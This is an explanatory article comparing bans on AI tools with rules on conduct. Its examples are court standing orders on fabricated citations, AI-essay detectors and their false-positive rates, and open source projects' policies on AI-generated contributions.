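# Banning a technology or regulating conduct: responses to AI harms compared

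## What a technology ban and a conduct rule are

When people do harm with artificial intelligence (AI) in their work or studies, institutions such as courts, schools, journals and software projects have to decide what to forbid. Their two basic options are a technology ban, which forbids using a tool whatever the result, and a conduct rule, which forbids or requires an act whatever tool the person used.

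Court filings illustrate the difference. Chatbots can produce references to nonexistent court cases, presented as confidently as real ones, and many lawyers and self-represented litigants have copied them into documents they file. Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in northern Ohio, responded with a technology ban: nobody may use AI to prepare any filing in his court, and anyone who does risks financial penalties, contempt or dismissal of the lawsuit. A judge can instead regulate conduct by allowing AI but punishing anyone who cites a nonexistent case. The two rules cover many of the same filings, but only the ban applies to a lawyer who harmlessly uses a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a sound brief, and only the conduct rule applies to a lawyer who makes up a case without using any software.

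### The kinds of rule

Conduct rules about AI mostly take one of three forms. A disclosure rule requires people to say whether and how they used AI. For example, Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania requires filers to plainly disclose any use of AI, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order*. A verification rule requires people to check AI output before submitting it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one state's court rules, which require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. An accountability rule makes people responsible for all the work they submit. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds filers fully responsible for accuracy, with or without AI.

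An access limit is a different kind of rule. It restricts who may submit work but places no condition on the tools they use. For example, a software project might accept changes only from its members.

Policies often mix these. Baylson's order requires both disclosure and a certificate that the filer has verified every citation. According to the Cincinnati Bar Association (2024), Judge Brantley Starr of Texas let filers certify either that they would not use AI to draft or that a person had checked whatever the AI drafted. This works as a verification rule, although the first option resembles a ban, because filers can comply and still use AI.

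### Bans as proxies

A judge presumably wants accurate filings, and a lawyer's use of AI matters only as some evidence of whether a filing is accurate. A ban on AI therefore regulates accuracy through a proxy. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of the consequences of using proxies.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) describes a rule as a generalization with a justification behind it. The minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is justified by the idea that only responsible people should drive. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some forty-year-olds do not, so the rule is both over-inclusive (it catches harmless cases) and under-inclusive (it misses harmful ones). Schauer also gives the example of a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which, read literally, keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but lets in bears and pigs.

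A ban on AI in court filings is also both too broad and too narrow. It covers a litigant without a lawyer who has a chatbot explain a form and then checks every word, but not a lawyer who copies a wrong citation from an old brief. It may also leave out some AI tools. Boyko's order exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, yet UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI legal research tools. If the exemption covers the AI features of those databases, the ban allows a known source of the errors it is meant to prevent.

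Schauer argues that a judge who always excuses the harmless cases no longer has a rule, only a rule of thumb. On his account, a rule exists when decision-makers treat the generalization as a reason to act even where it gives the wrong result. He allows for a middle position, in which the decision-maker looks for the best outcome in each case but counts the value of having a rule among the considerations. Even then, it seems easier to correct a rule that covers too much than one that covers too little. Admitting the guide dog seems a small liberty for an official to take, while stretching "dogs" to cover bears is a bigger assertion of power. Likewise, a judge could easily overlook a spell-checker under an AI ban, but could hardly use the ban to punish someone who invented a citation without AI.

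DeCew's (1994) review of *Playing By the Rules* sets out Schauer's main defences of rules, even though any rule is sure to go wrong sometimes. People who judge case by case also make mistakes, through bias, ignorance or confusion, and a rule is safer where those mistakes would be worse than its own. Rules also bring stability, and they allocate power by taking some decisions away from some people. An AI ban takes away the lawyer's decision about whether a chatbot's output is good enough to file. This is an argument for a ban, since the lawyers who file invented cases generally believed that the output was good enough. The argument depends on whether users judge AI output so badly that an institution does better by not letting them judge it at all.

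Conduct rules are also generalizations, so it would be unfair to compare an imperfect ban with a perfect conduct rule. For example, a brief that cites only real cases can still mislead. But a rule against citing nonexistent cases fits its purpose more closely than a ban does, because citing one is itself a harm to the court and the other side, or very close to one. Disclosure rules are less directly tied to the harm, because a lawyer who uses AI carefully without disclosing it breaks the rule but misleads nobody about the law.

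### Deciding in advance or afterwards

An institution also has to choose when to settle what its rule means. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving over 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". Lawyers call the first instruction a rule and the second a standard. This distinction is separate from the one between bans and conduct rules. "Cite only real cases" is a conduct rule as precise as a ban, while "use AI responsibly" is a conduct rule that gets its content only when somebody judges a case.

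*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort of working out a law's content in advance with the effort of leaving it open. Working it out in advance takes more effort at the start, but people can then understand the law more easily and officials can apply it more easily. Leaving it open saves drafting work but makes each later case take more effort. The more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for a rule fixed in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school spends 100 hours writing a detailed AI policy and one hour on each case under it, or 10 hours writing a vague policy and four hours on each case. The detailed policy takes 90 more hours to write and saves three hours per case, so it makes up the extra time after 30 cases.

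That calculation assumes the policy won't need revising, which is a shaky assumption with AI. Boyko's ban exempts ordinary search engines such as Google and Bing, but search engines now generate summaries with AI. Another order from the same court, the Northern District of Ohio, extends its ban to these summaries, known as AI Overviews. A ban's definitions have to be updated when tools change like this. A rule about fake citations doesn't need such updates, because a nonexistent case is easy to define and the definition doesn't depend on the tool.

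Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked a related question: when should the state regulate a risky activity in advance, and when should it let people act and make them pay for the harm they cause? Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations. Two usually favour liability. People doing the activity often know its risks better than a regulator does, and liability is cheaper to administer because the authorities act only after something goes wrong. The other two favour regulation. Some wrongdoers could not pay for the harm they do, and some would never be sued, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to them. In either case, the threat of having to pay afterwards deters them less.

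Irreversible harm is not one of Shavell's four factors, but it is similar to the inability to pay. No payment can restore what is lost, and nobody can cover the damages from a large enough disaster. A fake citation in a court filing is much easier to remedy, because the person who filed it signed the document, the court can strike it out, and most lawyers can afford a fine of a few thousand dollars.

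The administrative saving can be very large. Shavell (2012) illustrates this in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* with the example of restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. If an inspector visits every restaurant at $500 a visit, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. If a court investigates only after a fire, also at $500, enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant with sprinklers, because only 1% of them have fires. Restaurants still install sprinklers, because going without them means an expected liability of $4,000 (4% of $100,000). Random inspections narrow the difference but do not remove it, because inspectors must keep visiting at the same rate even when every restaurant complies, whereas sprinklers reduce the number of fires a court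 has to investigate.

A teacher who enforces a ban on AI must treat every essay as suspect, including honest ones, while a court that punishes fake citations needs to investigate only when somebody cannot find a cited case. But Shavell's result depends on the harm being noticed, and some AI harms are not. A student who has a chatbot write an essay mostly loses the learning, and no victim complains. This is arguably the best reason for schools to police the tool even though courts can wait for the harm.

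Judging conduct afterwards also has a chilling effect, meaning that people give up permitted or harmless activity because they fear breaking a rule or being accused. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that firms respond by staying out of useful activities. Clear safety standards set in advance can then increase activity, if complying with them shields a firm from some or all of its liability. A lawyer facing a vague duty to use AI "appropriately" might avoid it altogether, but would be reassured by a precise instruction to look up every citation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

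### Deterrence and detection

In the usual economic account of deterrence, a rule deters a calculating person when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. The lowest probability of detection that deters such a person is therefore the gain divided by the penalty.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot saves a lawyer $1,500 worth of time on a brief and that the fine for any breach is $5,000. A lawyer who breaks a ban on AI gains the whole $1,500, so the court must catch at least 30% of breaches to deter them. Under a rule against fake citations, the lawyer can still use the chatbot, so breaking the rule saves only the time it takes to look up the cases. If that time is worth $300, catching 6% is enough. Deterring breaches of the ban therefore takes a detection rate five times as high, and those breaches are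 also much harder to detect.

Breaches of a ban on AI tools are harder to detect than fake citations. A fake citation appears in the filed document, where anyone with access to a legal database can check it and nearly always get a clear yes or no. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so. Tool use happens on the writer's own computer and may leave no trace in the text, since a person could have written the same sentence. Courts and tribunals can identify fake citations without establishing AI use. Law360 Canada (2026) counted 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 in which Canadian courts and tribunals flagged a total of at least 211 nonexistent cases. They found or presumed AI use in 82 of those decisions and made no such finding in the other 29.

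Violations of some conduct rules are easier to detect than violations of a ban, but this is not true of every rule. People break a disclosure rule by using AI without saying so, which is as hard to detect as breaking a ban. A verification rule falls in between, because nobody can see whether a lawyer checked the citations, but they can see an error that got through. Accountability rules avoid the problem most completely, because the institution only has to find a fault in the work, not how it got there.

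Fake citations persist even though they are easy to detect. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, and Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. The database excludes fake citations with no link to AI and AI use that caused no trouble, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Part of the total must also come from more people using AI and more people checking citations. But the deterrence formula also assumes that people weigh the odds of being caught. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, describes lawyers who unknowingly file invented cases, and a penalty does little to deter someone who does not know the cases are fake.

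### What happens when a detector does the looking

An institution enforcing a ban on AI-written text may use detection software, which estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. The software misses some AI-written work and wrongly flags some human work as AI-made, an error called a false positive. How much false positives matter depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that break the rule.

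If AI wrote 5% of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 40 of the 50 AI-written essays and 19 of the 950 human ones. About a third of the 59 accused students would be innocent, even though the false positive rate is only 2%. If AI wrote 10% of the essays and the false positive rate were 1%, the detector would flag 80 AI-written essays and 9 human ones, and about one in ten accused students would be innocent.

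If b is the share of work that is AI-written, d the share of that work the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then the share of the accused who are innocent is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db). This share rises as f rises and falls as b or d rises.

| Base rate | AI-written essays caught | False positive rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Innocent share of accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
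| 5% | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 8 | about 20 | 71% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

The row with the 1% base rate describes a ban that almost everyone obeys. The better the ban works, the larger the share of accusations that are false, because there are fewer guilty people left to catch. The bottom row describes evasion, or breaking a rule while avoiding detection. If students learn to reword the output, or newer models write more like people, the detector catches fewer guilty students but still flags as many innocent ones.

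The errors also add up for individuals. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who hands in ten essays a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a machine's would be flagged repeatedly. Drafts and notes help a wrongly accused student, but they don't prove that the student wrote the essay unaided, whereas a lawyer wrongly accused of inventing a case can produce the case.

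### Four questions for any rule

Four questions bring out most of the differences between one rule and another, whichever institution wrote it.

A rule is easy to enforce when the submitted work contains the evidence of a breach, and the accused can respond to that evidence. If the evidence is instead in how somebody made the work, the institution has to rely on confessions, software or guesses.

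A rule can reduce honest use by forbidding harmless uses outright or by making people cautious enough to abandon permitted ones. That caution can also affect people who use no AI, who start to write worse so as not to look like a machine.

Under a ban, the institution has to police use of the technology. Verification rules require people to check what they submit, but when they don't, the reader has to deal with any errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that fake citations distract them from the merits of their cases.

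When an AI model stops inventing legal cases, a citation rule becomes easy to obey, but people who obey a ban give up a better tool. The ban also becomes harder to enforce, because AI-written text contains fewer telltale mistakes.

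## Open source projects that ban AI-generated contributions

Open source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. A contributor copies the code, edits it and submits the changes for review, usually as a pull request. A maintainer reads them, asks for corrections, and then merges or rejects them. Few people know the code well enough to do this review. The project has to maintain whatever it merges, often long after the contributor has moved on.

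Open source projects were short of reviewers even before AI. The makers of the Godot game engine write in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that they had "successfully ignored" the problem until AI made pull requests much easier to produce. Reviewing a pull request still takes as much work as before. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) adds that the time needed to write a plausible change used to limit the number of submissions and show maintainers that a newcomer was serious.

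Bug reports cause similar trouble. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes the flood of reports at QEMU, a program that imitates one computer's hardware on another. One account filed 120 plausible-looking reports within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and it took a reader a while to find that it described a program stopping when deliberately given junk data. Developers call the worst of this material AI slop, low-quality AI-made work submitted in volume.

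### The reasons projects give

Robles and German collected the AI policies of 209 projects and found 42 that prohibit AI contributions. An AI model first classified the policies, and the researchers then checked every one by hand. One of their two sources is a hand-picked list that includes many projects with strong objections to AI, so the counts don't show how common bans are in general. They are more useful for showing why projects ban AI. Most projects gave several reasons.

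| Reason for the ban | Projects | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 81% |
| Code quality | 33 | 79% |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 57% |
| Contributors cannot certify their right to submit the code | 15 | 36% |
| Community trust and culture | 15 | 36% |
| Newcomers' learning | 14 | 33% |
| Ethics (labour, consent, environment) | 8 | 19% |
| Security | 3 | 7% |

The study also groups the projects by main reason: quality for 18, legal uncertainty for 16 and ethics for 8. The grouping looks a little rough because it has no category for projects whose main concern is newcomers.

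Quality and workload lead the list of reasons for bans, although projects could already refuse bad code before AI. Maintainers have to read a pull request to find out that it is bad, and they don't have time to. A ban lets them refuse AI-written work without reading it, provided they can recognise it at a glance.

Bans on AI-generated contributions vary widely in scope. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks these policies, quotes 22 bans as of November 2026. The stb code libraries ban even code that AI has only reviewed, while pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, bans work "created substantially by AI tools". Meilisearch, a search engine with AI features, applies its ban to outside contributors. A catalogue of add-ons for the chatbot Claude bans AI-assisted pull requests because it gets too many, so its ban is about workload rather than opposition to AI.

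### Copyright and provenance

QEMU requires every contributor to sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. In June 2025 it banned AI-generated contributions, arguing in its *code provenance* policy that nobody could confidently sign the certificate for AI output. AI companies train their models on large amounts of code under restrictive or incompatible licences, and the law had not settled the copyright status of what the models produce. QEMU refused any contribution if it knew or suspected that AI had helped write it. Contributors could still use AI for research and debugging, as long as none of the output went into the submitted change.

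Copyright gives a project a fairly good reason to act in advance. Copied code can sit in a project for years before its owner notices, and by then other code may depend on it. The volunteer who submitted it probably couldn't pay for the damage. Shavell favours regulation over liability under these conditions. An AI ban is still a proxy for a rule against infringing code, though, because people can also paste in code they have no right to use, and the Developer Certificate of Origin covers that case whatever tool they used.

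QEMU's reason for a total ban weakened within a year. In *docs/devel*, a proposed revision of the policy, Bonzini (2026) argued that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable but had become "harder to justify" as the tools improved. Projects that accepted AI code had not run into serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. Bonzini still doubted that careful reading could catch copied code, so he proposed allowing AI only where the project could easily remove the result: tests, documentation, mechanical edits and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else would need a maintainer's prior agreement.

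Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, spotted a weakness in that last provision. Each maintainer can decide how much to take on if the aim is to spare maintainers work, but the limit should apply to the whole project if the aim is to reduce the damage from code it may have to remove. Maydell was least happy about AI-written documentation, because code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only a human reader can catch an error in documentation. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is a great help to developers who aren't native English speakers.

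QEMU replaced the ban in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Contributors may now submit AI-generated code, which the project can test, if they mark it with a line beginning "AI-used-for:" and take responsibility for it. The developers could not agree about large changes and put off that decision. They also added a restriction on text that maintainers have to read. People must write their own messages, descriptions and bug reports, though AI may correct their grammar and they may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. As recently as September, Bennée had written that QEMU did not ban AI in bug reports and asked only that reporters disclose it and trim the text.

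Under the guidelines of NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, AI-generated code is "presumed to be tainted" and developers may not add it without prior written approval (Harper, *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*). The project's core team can give that approval, so a developer may be able to add AI-generated code by showing where it came from, for example a model trained only on code that NetBSD may legally use. The online game Veloren uses nearly the same wording but allows no exception, so it bans AI-generated code outright.

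Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, partly over copyright. Harper reports that the project also cites quality and ethics, including AI's use of natural resources and its usefulness to scammers. A court ruling that settled the copyright question would not resolve the other two concerns.

### Training newcomers

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its rule, quoted in Willison (2026), forbids using large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) for pull requests, bug reports or comments, including for translation.

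*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains the reasoning behind Zig's ban. Loris Cro is responsible for community matters at the foundation behind Zig. The project receives more pull requests than it can process, but its developers help newcomers fix imperfect work rather than accept only polished submissions, because some of those newcomers will become trusted regulars. Cro compares this to poker, where people say that you play the person and not the cards. A reviewer who corrects a newcomer's code is betting on the newcomer. By this reasoning, even a perfect pull request is a poor bet if an AI wrote it, because reviewing it doesn't help train a future contributor.

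Unlike QEMU's legal argument, this one still holds as AI improves. Willison mentions a related idea that becomes more persuasive as models get better. If an LLM wrote most of a pull request, the maintainer could ask their own LLM to solve the same problem and skip the discussion with a stranger.

Cro accepts that an LLM user could in theory be a good contributor, but argues that Zig has no reason to take the risk while it has a huge pool of other people to choose from. His argument therefore depends on the size of that pool. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his software component for building terminal programs, involve AI in some way. If that became normal everywhere, Zig would have a much smaller pool, and a less popular project might have almost nobody left.

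The ban is also broader than Cro's reasoning supports, because it covers experienced contributors, whom Zig has already trained. Robles and German found five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, that let maintainers exempt people they trust. Other projects reserve easy tasks for newcomers who work without AI. Either approach would protect the training of beginners while forbidding less, although Zig would have to decide who counts as trusted.

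The best-known case of Zig's ban deterring a contribution involves Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Bun's developers wrote it in Zig and use AI heavily, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, bought the project in December 2025. The developers keep their own modified copy of Zig, and a change to that copy made compiling Bun four times as fast. They said the ban was why they did not plan to offer the change to Zig. According to a correction in Willison's account, a core Zig developer explained that the team would have refused the change anyway because of its consequences for the design of the language. The case is good evidence that a ban can stop people from offering AI-made work, but weak evidence that Zig lost something it wanted.

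### Ethical objections

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the widely used copyright licences, stopped accepting AI-generated code in December 2025. Its *Avoiding generative AI development tools* makes a partly practical case. It cites a 2025 study by the research group METR, in which developers took 19% longer when they used AI, and warns that AI teaches the wrong skills to students in mentoring programmes. The productivity figure is out of date, since METR tested the tools of early 2025. De Icaza, who has seen AI-written fixes arrive throughout this period, says they went from wrong or lazy to roughly right over the last year.

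The technology team also objects to the harm done in developing and deploying the tools, which would make it reluctant to use them even if they helped. In a passage that Robles and German quote, the developers of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, object to the exploitation of workers, to training on people's work without consent or payment, and to the energy and water that AI consumes.

These projects object to the use of the tool itself, so their ban is not really a proxy for harmful conduct and has no harmless cases to catch by accident. A conduct rule about quality would not address their objection. The more natural criticism is that one small project's refusal makes almost no difference to an AI company. The postmarketOS developers seem to have a different aim, since they write that they do not want to perpetuate the harms "even if only indirectly", and a person can reasonably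 refuse to take part in something without expecting to stop it.

Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts code for other projects, including Zig, had both ethical and cost reasons for its ban. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning software that people have AI write for them. About half of the active members took part. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) explain the ban in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*. AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages for training, overload Codeberg's servers. A storage drive that used to cost €700 now costs €3,700. Some one-person projects with virtually no users consume as much storage and automated testing as the largest community projects.

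The ban addresses some of these complaints better than others. It does nothing about crawlers or the price of drives. Codeberg can measure how much storage and testing each project uses on its servers, so it could limit those resources instead. Limits would catch wasteful projects regardless of who wrote them and spare a small AI-made tool that uses almost nothing. But they wouldn't address the members' broader worry that LLMs endanger free software as a whole. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues argue that people who adopt LLMs tend to write single-use programs from scratch instead of sharing their programs and improving one another's.

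Robles and German expect better AI output or clearer law to lead some projects to revisit their bans. They think projects with ethical or community objections are less likely to change course just because the technology improves. QEMU fits this prediction well, but Libreboot, which makes free software that starts up a computer, complicates it. Libreboot's founder remains strongly critical of generative AI, yet Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that he dropped a total ban in November 2026 as unrealistic. Libreboot builds on coreboot, which accepts AI-generated code, so Libreboot was already distributing some. Removing it all could have meant maintaining separate versions of other people's software, which the project lacked the resources to do.

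Libreboot now tries to reduce the amount of AI code without promising to eliminate it. It removed a laptop battery management feature after the underlying code received an AI-generated fix. But it plans to accept code that replaces proprietary Intel software, even though the founder suspects that AI helped write it, because getting rid of proprietary code matters more to the project. The ban failed without anyone needing to change their mind about the ethics of AI, and the same could happen to any project that bans AI code but depends on projects that don't.

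Some projects may still move toward a ban. In *Add QEP428*, nyalldawson, a contributor to the mapping program QGIS, proposed changing the project's AI policy to a strict "not allowed". The proposal followed a mailing-list discussion in September 2026.

### Detecting AI-written code

AI use can leave several traces. Some coding tools add a line to a change naming themselves as a co-author. An account that files dozens of reports in a few minutes is almost certainly using automation. AI-written material can also contain errors that a person would have caught by testing it. Creative Commons quotes a maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, replying to someone who reported a security flaw in it. The code meant to demonstrate the flaw never ran curl.

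Code review may expose AI use, because contributors who don't understand their own code struggle to discuss it. De Icaza describes people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces.

These traces identify careless users, but someone who deletes the co-author line, tests the code, and answers questions in their own words leaves few of them. Bennée also writes that slop has become harder to identify and reports have become more plausible, so QEMU's developers have had to debate how much effort to spend on reports, since they could miss a real problem by dismissing one.

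Some maintainers act on suspicion alone, as QEMU's old policy allowed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a maintainer correctly suspects half of all AI-written pull requests and wrongly suspects one in ten human-written ones, and refuses every pull request they suspect. If 80% of pull requests are AI-written, as de Icaza estimates for his project, about 5% of the refused ones were written by humans. If only 5% of pull requests are AI-written, about 79% of the refused ones were written by humans. A wrongly refused contributor loses much less than a student falsely accused of cheating, but has no good way to prove the suspicion wrong, and a newcomer may not come back.

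The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also maintains open source software, rejected a ban on AI-generated contributions. EFF says that LLM use is "so pervasive a blanket ban is impractical to enforce", and that banning a tool goes against its general ethos. It instead requires contributors to understand the code they submit, disclose their use of LLMs, and write comments and documentation themselves.

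The enforcement argument counts against much of EFF's own policy. Its disclosure rule is as hard to enforce as a ban, and its requirement that people write the documentation is itself a small technology ban. Only the requirement that contributors understand their code is easier to enforce, because a maintainer can ask them why it works as it does. That also takes review time, but the maintainer can stop as soon as the answers are poor.

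### What a ban does without detection

Defenders of bans mostly accept that some violations will go undetected. Cro says that people who object on these grounds have completely missed the point, because Zig's rule is about which contributors to invest in. Petridis (2026), a GNOME desktop developer, argues in the post *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that such policies are meant to shape social norms.

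A ban also gives maintainers a clear ground for refusal, because they can point to the rule. Without one, a maintainer who closes a suspicious pull request may have to read the code to explain what is wrong with it. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screen savers, writes in a policy that Robles and German quote, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

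A ban can also change what honest people do. Bun's developers are open about using AI, and they held back their change without anyone having to detect it. But if the aim is to keep out slop, a ban deters the wrong people. Contributors who obey it have read the rules and respect them, and their AI-assisted work is probably better than average. Somebody who submits AI slop in bulk may never read the policy. A disclosure rule can also be ignored by dishonest contributors, but it lets honest ones submit their AI-assisted work with a label.

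Robles and German's study doesn't show how far bans reduce AI use overall, because it examined the text of policies and not the contributions that arrived afterwards. Finding out would require comparing similar projects with and without bans. The detection problem would arise again, since researchers would have to identify which contributions were AI-written.

### The r/opensource ban

In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where developers share their software, went further than any of these projects. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that they no longer accept posts about a project if it "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". The moderator who announced the rules said that there was no objective way to tell a mostly AI-written project from one whose developer used an LLM to check for bugs, and that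 moderators would use their discretion.

The moderators also required projects to be at least a year old, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. These conditions are easier to check than AI use, but they are poor evidence of it. One package no longer qualifies, although its developer had maintained it alone for nine years without AI and it had more than 300 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the rules now excluded Linux, arguing that its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it.

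The rules told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", saying that moderators can't tell AI-written text from AI-translated text. Another moderator publicly disagreed. The rule hurts people who may have written all of their software themselves and need help only with the announcement.

A project can ban AI translation and still include contributors who aren't fluent in English. Zig forbids it but invites contributors to post in their own language and lets readers translate for themselves. QEMU's new rules let people use AI to correct their grammar. De Icaza, who is Mexican, says he had an AI tool fix the English in his blog post about AI contributions.

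Besides excluding projects directly, the rules probably deter some developers from posting, because the moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks them for an exception. The moderators linked this policy to an estimate of 20 such messages a day. A developer who isn't sure whether a project breaks a rule that even the moderators can't apply objectively can't safely ask them, so the cautious choice is not to post.

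## Open source projects that set conditions on AI use

Most open source projects with a written AI policy allow AI under conditions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI rules for contributors in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281. Each researcher classified a third of the policies by hand. As a check, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the answers.

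Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which usually means that contributors must understand, test and be able to explain what they submit. Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% hold the contributor responsible for the submission.

These are shares of policies, and most projects have no policy. The search found none in about 88% of the popular projects, so a newcomer will usually find no rule on AI. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found 118 policies, of which 78% allowed AI. Some of the rise to 83.3% may come from classification rather than looser rules, because the earlier study grouped policies that merely discourage AI with bans.

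Projects are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbid AI in comments, discussions and similar messages, while 13.9% permit it. A project can therefore accept AI-written code but ban AI-written replies to a reviewer's questions.

The policies also change often. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that projects had already revised 51%. Only 31 of the edits came with a clear explanation. Eight of those tightened quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, five enforced human accountability and three restricted AI use further. Conditions evidently need updating, as bans do, although some of the early edits may be fixing hasty first drafts.

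### Prohibit, set boundaries or judge quality

Projects with similar complaints about AI write quite different rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, compared the February 2026 rules of 67 prominent projects and communities and sorted them by how each understood the problem.

Fourteen of the 67 projects prohibit AI-generated contributions. They treat AI output as a risk that review can't deal with, usually because its legal origin is uncertain, and QEMU was still in this group at the time. Forty accept AI-assisted work under rules written specifically for it. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on cloud systems, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer. The other thirteen judge contributions only on quality. Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, says it isn't interested in policing tools and applies the same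 expectations to everyone.

The groups overlap. Yang and colleagues found a mixture of approaches in 23 of the 67 cases, and 43% of the projects that set boundaries also exclude some kinds of AI submission outright, such as unverified security reports. The two researchers who sorted the cases disagreed mostly about whether a project was setting boundaries or judging quality. Yang and colleagues chose projects that had explicit AI rules, so their numbers don't show how common each approach is.

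Judging only quality is the purest conduct rule of the three, because it drops the proxy and the test is whether the work is good. It doesn't help with every problem, though. Yang and colleagues advise projects to work out what is going wrong first. Projects short of reviewers may not need special AI rules, since existing limits on size and quality can be enough. Such rules are probably needed when the concern is copyright, because reviewers can't tell where code came from by judging its quality.

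### Disclosure tags at the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may use AI, and they mark its use with a tag in the commit message, the note that accompanies each change. The person submitting the change takes full responsibility for it and must personally sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which an AI tool may not sign. QEMU once banned AI because of this certificate, while the kernel's developers let contributors judge for themselves whether they can sign it.

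The kernel's policy describes the tag as a way to track AI's changing role in development. The tag also has a legal use. Hora and colleagues point out that AI models sometimes reproduce their training data almost word for word, and that disclosure helps a project check the affected code later. The kernel recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies", which makes the tag less useful for tracing copied code. If one model turned out to be copying, maintainers could find the tagged changes but couldn't tell which came from that model.

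Projects haven't settled on a common way to disclose AI use, so a contributor who follows one project's rule can easily break another's. Most projects that name a place for the disclosure want it in the pull request description, while others want it in the commit message. RustPython, a Python interpreter, requires a tag beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", which coding tools often add by themselves. Requests, a popular Python library, makes contributors delete any tag that credits an AI as co-author.

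Many projects ask contributors to disclose AI use only when it is "significant" or "substantial", without defining those terms. Godot is more precise than most because it presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often people comply with disclosure rules. Deno, another program for running JavaScript, tries to encourage honesty by promising no penalty for using AI. But it rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use, so it may turn away contributors who used none.

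Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. A tag helps reviewers decide which changes to read most carefully only if some changes don't carry it. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents had reached close to 30% of projects on GitHub by early 2026, and 76% of new ones. Some projects have responded by asking for more detail. Kornia, a computer vision library, has contributors choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. It accepts that the line between the last two is fuzzy and promises not to punish anyone over that distinction.

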